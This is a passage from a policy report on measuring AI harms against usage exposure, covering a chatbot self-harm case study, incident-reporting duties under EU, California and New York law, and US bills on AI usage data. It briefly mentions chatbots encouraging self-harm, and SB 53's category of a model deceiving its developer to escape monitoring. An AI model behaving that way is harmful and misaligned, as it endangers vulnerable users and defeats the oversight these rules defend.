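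The two series hardly moved together. Their correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for delays in reporting raised it only to 0.20. Abraham and colleagues also used each source separately to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The results agreed in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Some of the mismatch arises because the database's series includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas that a human driver was supervising. Even so, using news reports to judge when collisions were becoming more common in California would have been little better than guessing.

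Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of recorded incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to decline. The decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27), but nobody could have looked for it without mileage figures. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a sound measure of exposure.

### Separating harm from exposure

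Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for comparing two periods using whatever public evidence exists. The analyst first writes a "monitoring question" with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to be counted and the timeframe. For the triage tool, the question might be "In each calendar year (timeframe), how many emergency patients in US hospitals (subject) whose urgency an AI tool ranks (opportunity) are harmed because the tool ranked them too low (risk event)?" The subject and opportunity define the exposure, E, and the risk event defines the harm, H.

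The analyst then estimates H and E separately for each period, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. An authoritative source gives the figure directly, as mandatory crash reports do.
2. No single source is complete, so the analyst combines partial ones, such as a survey and a census.
3. No usable figures exist, so experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, and the analyst abstains.

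The result is only as certain as the less certain of the two estimates. Incident databases usually provide only a minimum for H, because the true number of harms should be at least as high as the number recorded.

The change in harm per unit of exposure between periods 1 and 2 is

ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

A negative result means each use has become less harmful. Suppose hospitals use the triage tool on 2 million patients in one year and 10 million in the next, and recorded cases of harm rise from 40 to 120. Harm has tripled while use has grown fivefold, so the result is ln 3 − ln 5 = 1.10 − 1.61 = −0.51. Since e^−0.51 is 0.6, the risk to each patient has fallen by 40%, from 20 cases per million to 12, even though 80 more patients were harmed than in the first year.

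This holds even if the hospitals recognise only a tenth of the cases, as long as that share is the same in both years, because it cancels out of H₂/H₁. For this reason Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals. But suppose the hospitals recognise a tenth of the cases in the first year and, after some publicity, a fifth in the second. Recorded cases then rise from 40 to 240, and the result is ln 6 − ln 5 = +0.18, which makes the tool look 20% more dangerous even though it has become 40% safer.

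AI incident reporting may well be unstable in this way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing pressures on the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI produces more reports as use grows, but each failure becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. Nobody knows which pressure is stronger in a given year.

The two trends together place the question in one of five classes.

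| Class | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent investigation, and perhaps regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Continued monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Keep existing measures |
| Unclassifiable | One or both trends flat or too uncertain | | Collect better data |

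The invented triage example is classed as "mitigating", which sounds reassuring even though harm tripled that year. Mengesha and colleagues therefore insist that analysts read the class together with the totals.

To show how certain a classification is, the analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate. A computer draws many random combinations of values within these ranges and counts how often each class occurs. If the direction of a trend differs between draws, the computer moves some of the weight to "unclassifiable".

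### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main case study covers conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It compares how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 involve the chatbot encouraging these thoughts or failing to discourage them.

Mengesha and colleagues first had a language model search the AI Incident Database. It found 2 matching records from 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 from 2025. The 2025 records were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three broader stories. The model's estimate of the harm described in the records rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

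Almost all of that increase came from two of the broader stories. One was a statement by OpenAI on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote harm. OpenAI's decision to publish a statistic therefore helped multiply the recorded harm several thousand times. The framework's software is supposed to give no result when either year has fewer than three full matches, so these records could not have established a trend by themselves.

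The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

No source gave the number of relevant conversations, so they estimated exposure in four steps.

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide (140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025) and filled in the months between.
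2. They assumed that 18% of these users were in the US, and scaled the result up to cover other chatbots by using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
3. They applied an OpenAI figure from October 2025, that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
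4. They added up the months, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

To estimate the number of harmful conversations, they multiplied the monthly conversations by the share of bad replies, which they inferred from OpenAI's published test results. They put this share at 60% through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

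Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3. The log change in harm per conversation is ln(4/2.4) − ln(12/4) = 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59, so the share of bad replies fell by 44%, from 60% to 33%. With an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the classifier assigned 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium.

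The same inputs that give the 58.6% weight also give a probability of about 84% that replies improved. The weight is lower because the classifier penalises uncertainty about the direction of a trend.

The inputs are a more basic source of uncertainty. The harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by the share of bad replies OpenAI found in tests of its own models, so the fall in harm per conversation comes from applying OpenAI's results to every chatbot in the country. OpenAI ran those tests on particularly difficult conversations, so the share of bad replies in ordinary ones may have been much lower than 60%.

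The estimate of exposure also looks high. The same paper reports that about 249 million US adults use the internet, so the figure of 243 million weekly chatbot users must count many people more than once. If the number of relevant conversations grew less than about 1.8-fold, total harm fell in 2025 instead of rising.

### What better usage data would have changed

The companies' usage records could have replaced most of these assumptions. Each company could have counted the relevant conversations every month with the same classifier, then graded a random sample of the replies. If that had reduced the uncertainty factor for harm from 2 to 1.1 without changing the estimates, the weight on mitigating would have risen from 59% to about 93%.

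Better data might also have changed the answer for the people most at risk. Most of the widely reported deaths involved teenagers, many of whom use chatbots that play a character and tend to agree with the user. Character.AI, the largest such service, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. If its replies got worse while ChatGPT's improved, the risk to teenagers could have been rising while the national average fell. Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

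Monthly figures would have been most useful for early warning. Under the paper's assumptions, US users had about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024. As use grew, the number rose to well over 100,000 a week in July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 in December, after OpenAI changed its models. Yearly totals show only a rise. Someone watching the monthly figures could have warned of the problem during the 19 months when the share of bad replies was not improving, and could have seen within weeks that the new models worked.

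The paper's result for driverless cars is firmer because companies must report crashes. US regulators recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles fell from more than nine to fewer than six, and the weight on mitigating was 91%. However, the mileage for 2025 still depended partly on company announcements.

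The other three worked cases could not be classified. They concerned AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but nobody knows how many people the fraudsters approached, because attackers do not report their failed attempts. The method therefore works better on accidents and faults than on deliberate misuse, where a government may need warning most.

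Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes to supply the missing denominator by recording routine use. A language model would score each recommendation that an AI system gives a professional, such as a doctor or loan officer, on whether it follows the institution's policy and the available evidence. The software would also record whether the professional overruled the recommendation. The data would include every interaction, so rates could be calculated directly from it. Tempest-Walters has not yet tested whether low scores predict harm.

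### What companies must report

Mandatory reporting could at least make the harm figures more complete. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues had found AI-specific reporting duties only in the EU, California and New York.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom, and how fast | What is published | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | National authorities, in up to 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure) | No duty to publish | In practice, probably December 2027 |
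| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | EU AI Office, without undue delay | No duty to publish | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | Anonymised annual report, from 2027 | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | New office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | Annual reports | 1 January 2027 |

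The start date for Article 73 is inferred from the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules. For AI in regulated products, the date would be August 2028.

The EU's rules cover "serious incidents". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the four kinds: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A death caused by the triage tool would qualify, but a three-hour wait probably would not if the patient recovered.

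California's threshold is much higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a handful of companies have built. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's parameters, and this results in death or injury
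- a catastrophic risk leads to harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

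New York adopted California's definition in the final version of its law, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, but New York's period starts later. It begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that investigated for three weeks before reaching that conclusion could still report on time.

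Most of these duties begin only after someone has been harmed. If someone stole a frontier model's parameters, the developer would not have to report the theft under California's first category until it led to a death or injury. Only California's fourth category, on deception, clearly requires a report before any harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues for earlier reports when there is little time to intervene, the likely harm is severe and irreversible, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. For instance, a developer might notice that its model had helped someone with a biological weapon but never learn what that person did next.

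Near misses are mostly exempt too, although other dangerous industries collect them systematically. They are usually far more common than disasters, so they can reveal a pattern sooner. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which found that neither the EU nor California has a way to combine related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Millions of bad chatbot replies could therefore accumulate without requiring a report.

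Companies also can't report incidents they don't notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. California and New York both let the public file reports, which may help, but few people outside a company could tell that its model had escaped monitoring.

Outside researchers will see little of what is reported. California's public records law does not apply to the reports, though the state may pass them to the federal government or other agencies. The state must begin producing anonymised annual reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. A year's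 report could be nearly empty because there are so few frontier developers and the threshold is so high.

California's form requires four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. None of them measures how much the model is used. The state's existing rules for autonomous vehicles are a better precedent because they require companies to report both collisions and miles driven.

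## Bills in the US Congress to collect AI data

California's incident reports will not show how much people use the models involved. Five bills before the US Congress would have federal agencies collect data on the use of AI or its effects on jobs. Their sponsors want to help workers and training programmes prepare for change, and risk monitoring is not among their aims. But two of the bills would give a statistical agency AI companies' usage records, and the agency could combine the records that each company now analyses alone.

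The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from April, would let AI companies send the Labor Department summaries of their usage records. The Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, from December 2025, would provide for similar data sharing and create an AI Workforce Research Hub in the department. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (AI DATA Act) would extend federal surveys. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a 2025 Senate bill, would require large companies to report how many jobs they had cut or created because of AI. The *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (AWARE Act), a 2026 House bill, would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to collect data on AI use.

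As far as the public record shows, none of the five bills had become law by December 2026. The AWARE Act has gone furthest. A House committee approved an amended version on 25 June by 19 votes to 14, with only one Democrat in favour, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*. The other four went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, and as of mid-2026, trackers such as LegiScan's *Bill Texts* and Policy Soup's *S. 4742 (119th)* listed no vote on them after that. Any bill not passed by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

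| Bill | Who reports | Compulsory? | What | How often | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce Transparency Act (S.4476) | AI companies and their large business customers | No | AI use by task, place, adult age group and trend | No fixed schedule for companies; yearly report to Congress | Data at least 91 days old |
| AI DATA Act (S.4742) | Employers and households, through surveys | Agencies must ask, but the bill adds no duty to answer | Hiring and job losses by occupation; firms' AI use and its effects; how people spend their time | Monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on the survey | Not set |
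| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S.3108) | Listed companies, federal agencies and perhaps large private companies | Yes | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI | Quarterly | Reports within 30 days of the quarter's end, publication within 60 |
| AWARE Act (H.R. 9381), as introduced | BLS decides | BLS must collect, but the bill adds no duty to answer | AI use at work | Not set | Collection starts within 18 months of enactment |
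| PREPARE Act (S.3339), data sharing | AI developers, companies that run AI systems, others | No | Anonymised data on AI use at work | Published every six months, with exceptions | Not set |
| PREPARE Act, layoff notices | Employers planning mass layoffs | Yes | Whether AI was a substantial factor, and its estimated share of the job losses | With each notice | Before the layoff |

None of the bills would require an AI developer to hand over usage records. The only reports the bills would require from companies are about jobs, and these also have gaps.

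The Clarity Act would require companies to count the posts they decided not to refill because of AI, which layoff notices miss. This is useful because the fall in young workers' employment in the ADP payroll records came from reduced hiring. But the count would include only posts that somebody held in the previous quarter, so a bank that stopped creating fifty new graduate posts every autumn would not have to report the change.

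The PREPARE Act would add a statement about AI to the notices that federal law requires before mass layoffs, much as New York has done with its own form. Beech (2026) points out in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that these notices go to state and local governments but not the federal government. The bill would not change who receives them, so the Labor Department would have to gather the statements from the states before it could count them.

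The PREPARE Act would require agencies to revise five surveys within a year to find out which types of AI people and firms use, and how intensively. This would fill two gaps in the Census Bureau's two-weekly survey. A supervisor could then distinguish a firm that uses a language model all day from one with a simple forecasting tool. The AI DATA Act would require the Census Bureau to keep collecting AI data from businesses for ten years. Collection would then continue even if officials lost interest, though another change in the wording of the questions could still disrupt the series.

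### What the Workforce Transparency Act would collect

A company that chose to take part would sort its users' conversations into broad categories defined by the Labor Department, such as writing, coding, research or translation. It could break down the results by state or metropolitan area and by age group, and show how the mix changed over time. It would send only aggregate figures. BLS, working with the Census Bureau, would combine the figures from all participants in a public database.

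The biggest gain would come from shared categories. Anthropic counts conversations and OpenAI counts messages, so outsiders cannot simply add their figures together. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all support the bill, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. If all four took part and used the same format, the database would probably cover most chatbot use in the country, but the department's guidance on formats would not be binding.

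A company's first submission could also include data from the previous two years. The database could then show from the beginning whether a use was growing, which a new survey can't do because it has no baseline. A government could track how uses spread, such as whether people were using AI for coding in more states, or whether a use that began among people in their twenties had reached people in their fifties.

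But a regulator worried about chatbots' advice on industrial chemicals would learn very little. The relevant conversations might be filed under "research", along with questions about school projects and holidays. The department could create a narrower category, but only after publishing a proposal and inviting comments. Even then, the newest data would be three months old when they arrived.

The regulator would also not know which industries the questions came from, because the bill has no field for industry. A surge in "analysis" might come from banks, hospitals or students. The list of fields is not exhaustive, so a company could volunteer figures by industry if it had them.

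The bill also covers how use is distributed across categories but does not require the total amount of use. Anthropic's index has the same weakness. The bill has no field for how much users let the AI do unsupervised, how often the AI fails, or whether anyone was hurt.

The data would leave out some of the most important uses. The bill excludes systems that a company builds mainly for its own use and systems with a narrow technical function, which probably include tools that only rank emergency patients. The age groups cover only adults, so the figures would not show how teenagers use chatbots, although several widely reported deaths linked to chatbots involved teenagers.

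Excluding confidential information could remove much of the remaining business use from the data. A participant may not submit anything that a contract forbids it to disclose, or that it has promised to protect in its own policies. Business customers often want confidentiality terms, and AI that affects patients or borrowers is likely to run under a business contract. The definition of the data also leaves out whatever an AI company "has contractually defined as confidential". A company could therefore report less by rewriting its terms of service, and still count as a participant.

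The department could not attribute the published figures to any company, which would make changes hard to interpret. Suppose one company contributes 900 million conversations, of which 4% concern health, and another contributes 100 million, of which 30% do. Health then accounts for 66 million of the billion conversations, or 6.6%. If the second company withdraws, the published share drops to 4% although nobody has changed what they use AI for. The department could announce that a participant had left, but could not publish each company's figures to show that neither had changed. It also could not warn the public that a worrying pattern came from one company's model.

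Companies can leave at any time. Federal agencies may not draw an "adverse inference" against a company that declines to submit data, so they could not treat a refusal as a warning sign, even if the company's records were alarming. The department could go to court over a deliberate misrepresentation, but only in data that a company had submitted.

Most of these limits are reasonable for the bill's stated purpose. A college planning its courses does not need to know which company's chatbot people use, and strong protections make it easier for competitors to share data. The limits are a serious problem only if a government uses the database as a warning system.

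The PREPARE Act's data-sharing programme would be better suited to such a use. It sets no minimum age for the data and explicitly includes cloud companies, which may run models that others developed. BLS would also have to look for ways to correct the bias that arises when only some companies take part. But this programme is voluntary too, and the government could use the data only for statistics, not to enforce regulations.

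### Goldschlag's plan for existing surveys and records

Goldschlag makes eleven recommendations, most of which would improve existing government surveys and records. The simplest is to include AI questions in every Annual Business Survey and to run the longer supplement to the two-weekly survey once a year. Goldschlag would also add AI questions to the monthly household survey and the monthly survey of job openings, hires and layoffs.

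A more ambitious recommendation concerns the wage records that employers send to the states for unemployment insurance. The Census Bureau combines these records into a national database that can track workers from one employer to the next. The records include the employer's industry but not the worker's occupation, so they can show that hospitals employ fewer people, but not whether they employ fewer nurses or fewer billing clerks.

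The Bureau could add occupations to the wage records in two ways. Researchers have already built a large database of the occupations people write on their federal tax returns, which the Bureau could match to the wage records person by person. The states could also collect occupation codes from employers, as Washington state now does. The Bureau could process these codes fairly easily, but getting all the states to collect them in the same way would be hard.

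If the wage records included occupations, economists could repeat the Stanford study of young workers without depending on one payroll company's clients. If the records were also linked to firms' answers in the AI surveys, economists could compare the hiring of young programmers at firms that use AI and firms that do not. In *AI and the American Workforce*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July, Palagashvili (2026) supported the PREPARE Act but asked Congress to add this link and better data on occupations.

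These records would become available later than ADP's. Goldschlag estimates a publication delay of about nine months, and Beech estimates four to six months. To shorten the delay, Goldschlag suggests adding the National Directory of New Hires. Employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and states pass the records on at least twice a month.

The AI DATA Act would instead collect data on occupations through a monthly survey of hiring and job losses. This would be faster, but the current survey covers only about 16,000 workplaces, according to Beech, and the results for any one occupation could be based on very few of them. Goldschlag therefore prefers the wage records, which also spare employers another set of questions.

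### Matching customer lists to the business register

For risk monitoring, the most promising recommendation is that AI companies share information about their business customers with the statistical agencies. An AI company may know only that a customer called Lakeside Holdings pays it $2 million a year. Goldschlag thinks it unlikely that developers have the information to link usage to industry codes. The Census Bureau does have the codes, in its register of businesses. In outline, the matching could work like this:

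1. The AI company sends the Bureau each business customer's name and address, and how much the customer spends or uses.
2. The Bureau looks for the same business in its register, which covers all US employers outside farming. It already matches the companies named on patents in this way.
3. The register supplies the industry code, the number of employees and the location of each workplace. Lakeside Holdings turns out to run six hospitals.
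4. The Bureau adds up the customers in each industry and publishes the totals without names.

The register also lists businesses that are not the AI company's customers, so the Bureau could calculate adoption rates. If 1,500 of the company's customers were hospitals and the register listed 6,000 hospitals, a quarter of hospitals would be paying that company. Ramp cannot calculate such a national rate from its own customers' payments.

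With lists from several AI companies, the Bureau could estimate how far each industry depends on the same few suppliers. Financial supervisors try to learn similar things about banks, and these estimates would provide some of that information for industries such as health care or energy. The Bureau could also separate heavy users from light ones, which the standard adoption question does not do. Statistical confidentiality would still prevent it from telling a health regulator which hospitals were on the lists.

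Matching also has technical limits. An industry code applies to a workplace, while a customer account may cover a whole firm. If Lakeside Holdings also owned an insurance company, the Bureau would have to guess how to divide the $2 million between hospital care and insurance. It might divide the money by number of employees, but the insurance staff could easily use more AI per person than the hospital staff.

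A customer list also includes only direct buyers. If a software firm builds a triage tool on a developer's model and sells it to fifty hospital groups, the developer's list would include the software firm but none of the hospitals. The statistics would show one more software company using AI. To find the hospitals, the Bureau would also need the software firm's customer list, and perhaps the cloud company's. Staff who use personal accounts would not appear on any of these lists.

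### Burdens, budgets and unreliable answers

According to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs*, critics object that the Clarity Act could burden employers and bring bad publicity to companies that replace workers with AI. The bill is unclear on whether the published reports would name companies. If they did, companies would have a reason to attribute fewer layoffs to AI. The bill does let the Labor Department collect the answers through an existing survey, and requires it to keep any duties on private companies proportionate to their size. Goldschlag's use of wage records and customer lists would burden most employers even less, because they would have no new form to fill in.

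Funding may be a bigger obstacle. BLS's budget has fallen 19% since 2009 after adjusting for inflation, according to an American Statistical Association report cited in Axios' *Trump cuts threaten jobs, inflation data collection* (2025). The association also says that BLS stopped collecting consumer prices in parts of the country in 2025 and suspended researchers' access to its confidential data in the federal research data centres. Goldschlag's last recommendation is to fund more research in those centres.

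Bloomberg Government's *Trump Doubles Down on Labor Department Budget Cuts for 2027* (2026) reports that the government has proposed cutting the Labor Department's 2027 budget by 26%, although Congress had resisted similar cuts the year before. Under the proposal, the Bureau of Labor Statistics would save $14.5 million by suspending a new group of participants in its long-term surveys of individuals, whereas the AI DATA Act would require a new group every ten years.

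The bills offer little money to make up for this. The PREPARE Act authorises at least $22 million up to 2030, including $7 million for the data-sharing programme, but forbids additional funding for the Research Hub or the new survey questions. The AI DATA Act authorises "such sums as may be necessary", which Congress would still have to provide in a separate law. The Hub may not need a new law, since FedScoop reported in the spring that the Labor Department was close to launching such a hub. Goldschlag says the basic infrastructure already exists, but accepts that some of the recommendations need more money.

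A more basic objection to the reports on layoffs is that employers may not know the cause. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* treats it as an open question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) gives a discouraging precedent. From 2004 to 2011, BLS asked employers why they had made mass layoffs, and they attributed an average of 11,000 job losses a year to moving work abroad. Later research associated rising imports from China with the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year in the same period.

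The two figures measure different things, which explains much of the gap. An employer knows when it has moved its own factory abroad, but if it loses customers to a rival that imports cheaper goods, it sees only falling sales. AI could cause layoffs in the same indirect way. A translation agency that doesn't use AI might dismiss half its staff because its clients switched to chatbots, and could truthfully report that none of the layoffs were due to its own use of AI.

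Goldschlag accepts that employers' own assessments will become less useful over time, but thinks they could be informative in the short run. That seems right if agencies treat them as leads to investigate. A sudden cluster of reports from one industry would be worth checking, even if the reported national total was far too low. To measure the total effect, the Congressional Research Service recommends tracking how firms adopt AI, how workers' tasks change and how employment changes by occupation.

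Even good records from employers would miss people who leave employment to work for themselves. Palagashvili found that applications to start businesses that showed no sign of hiring staff soon rose by 26.8% between early 2024 and early 2026 in sectors highly exposed to AI, such as finance and professional services. In construction and wholesale trade, such applications fell by 0.4%. Palagashvili does not claim that AI caused the difference. In payroll data, a young analyst who starts a one-person business with the help of a chatbot looks the same as one who cannot find a job. Palagashvili recommends that the Census Bureau use records it already holds to publish a regular count of businesses likely to have no employees.

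## What early detection would require of a government

The bills in Congress would mostly produce statistics about work. A government that wanted early warning of danger would first have to decide which dangers to look for, because different organisations hold the earliest evidence of different dangers. Four developments seem especially important to detect: many critical services coming to depend on one model, AI agents gaining autonomy in high-stakes work, people rapidly taking up a newly dangerous capability, and AI companies relying heavily on their own models to build the next ones.

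### Which signal comes first, and who has it

The first sign that emergency departments are coming to depend on one AI model is a rise in the number of hospitals whose triage tools use it. A government could see this rise only by combining the software firms' customer lists with the accounts of the company that hosts the model. Each software firm knows which hospitals buy its tool and which model the tool uses. When a firm sells its tool to another hospital group, the host sees only that one customer is sending more requests. If four firms build triage tools on the same model, the host can add up their requests but may not know that they all come from emergency departments. An outage would also reveal the dependence, but only after patients' care had been delayed.

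Agents gain autonomy when somebody changes their permissions. Suppose a hospital group lets an agent reorder the queue without a nurse's approval. The software firm's logs will immediately start to include changes that no person confirmed, but any rise in harm might take weeks to notice. The signal to watch is therefore the share of important actions that agents take without approval, and the software firm and the hospital have the data to measure it. The hospital may have an earlier signal if nurses stop overruling the tool while they are still formally in charge, but this is vaguer because it could mean either that the tool has improved or that the nurses have stopped checking.

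A dangerous capability, such as finding exploitable flaws in hospital software, should first appear in the developer's pre-release tests. But Ziosi and colleagues describe the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, so tests may miss the capability. The first sign of people using it would be a new kind of request in the usage records, which the developer or host could find within days. Incident reports would come later, because attackers need time to prepare and victims need time to discover the attack.

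Heavy use of AI inside an AI company involves no sale, release or outside user. The early signals are how much computing power the company's agents use for research, how much of the agents' work staff still review, and how fast the company's models improve. Normally only the company has these figures.

### Nine requests to companies

Stein and colleagues drew up a preliminary list of data that governments could start requesting, with the drawbacks of each item. Hosts would usually provide the first four items and application developers the next three. The last two often depend on people observing what happens.

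| Data requested | What it would help a government do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of use | Measure how common AI applications are and how fast they grow | Coarse, and a survey may be enough |
| Volume by sector | Find over-reliance and market concentration in critical sectors | Could show competitors where the gaps in the market are |
| Volume by region | Compare economic outcomes with local AI use | The same |
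| Minutes per month that a host is unavailable | Limit the harm from outages as reliance grows | Competition already rewards reliability |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening CVs | Decide which uses to regulate first | Could show competitors where the gaps in the market are |
| Use of tools, such as a web browser | Judge how far AI could act alone | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
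| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Study over-reliance, flattery and failed safeguards | Privacy, and a biased sample because users know they are sharing |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measure misuse and test safeguards | Companies may look less hard for misuse, and attackers may learn from the figures |
| Incident reports | Prevent repeated failures and respond to crises | Cost, and difficulty defining an AI incident |

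Usage volume by sector would be the most useful measure for detecting dependence on one model, provided that hosts reported each model separately and software firms passed on which sectors their customers were in.

The share of consequential actions that no person approved would be a better measure of an agent's autonomy than its tool use. An agent that browses the web while a nurse watches has less autonomy than one that can only edit a queue but does so unsupervised all night. Outsiders would also need a way to tell which agent took an action, and Rao and colleagues found that identifiers for agents are not yet standard.

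The number of accounts a company closes for misuse depends partly on how many conversations it checks. A company that checks every conversation and closes 1,000 accounts may have less misuse than one that checks 1% of its conversations and closes 100. A government should therefore also ask how many conversations each company checked, which would weaken the incentive to keep the number of closures low by checking less.

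The list dates from 2024 and has no item on how AI companies use their own models.

### How quickly data go out of date

METR measures AI capability by "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, the growth that a government misses by using old data is

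growth missed = 2^(age of the data in months / 3.6)

Data 91 days old, the minimum age under the Workforce Transparency Act, understate the current level by a factor of about 1.8, and data two years old understate it by a factor of about 100. The table applies the formula to four sources just before each is updated, when its data are oldest.

| Source | Age of the newest data | Growth in time horizon missed |
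|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's two-weekly survey | 18 days | 1.1 times |
| Company data under the Workforce Transparency Act | At least 91 days | At least 1.8 times |
| US federal AI inventory | At least 12 months | At least 10 times |
| British survey of financial firms, if the next edition takes two years | 27 months | About 180 times |

These factors concern what models can do, which changes much faster than the number of firms using them. The Census Bureau's adoption rate rose by about seven percentage points in the eleven months to October 2026, so figures 91 days old would be about two points too low. A three-month delay therefore matters little for an adoption rate but a great deal for a description of what people use AI for, because models may have gained new abilities since the companies collected the data.

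The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the doubling time of 3.6 months is off by 10% in either direction, horizons would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 over 91 days, and by a factor of 67 to 170 over two years.

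The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters more for interpreting past progress than current progress, since the best models are now far past the 2-to-30-minute range.

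The bigger doubt is whether the measured horizons hold for real work. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by automatic checks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. The factors in the table are therefore better read as upper estimates for everyday work. They fit well-defined tasks better, including some dangerous ones, such as breaking into a computer system, that have a clear test of success.

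Publication is only part of the delay. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper about robots, Liu (2026) separates the time needed to see a change from the time needed to respond. The time needed to see a change depends on how often reports arrive, how old they are and what share of deployments they cover. The response time ends only with a substantive step, such as a formal review or a new obligation, not with a public statement. A regulator with two-week-old data that takes six months to act is 6.5 months behind, a factor of 3.5. One with 91-day-old data and a plan it can carry out within a month is about four months behind, a factor of 2.2. Few organisations seem to have such a plan. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said it was unclear what should happen once monitoring detects an anomaly.

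### Small samples and false alarms

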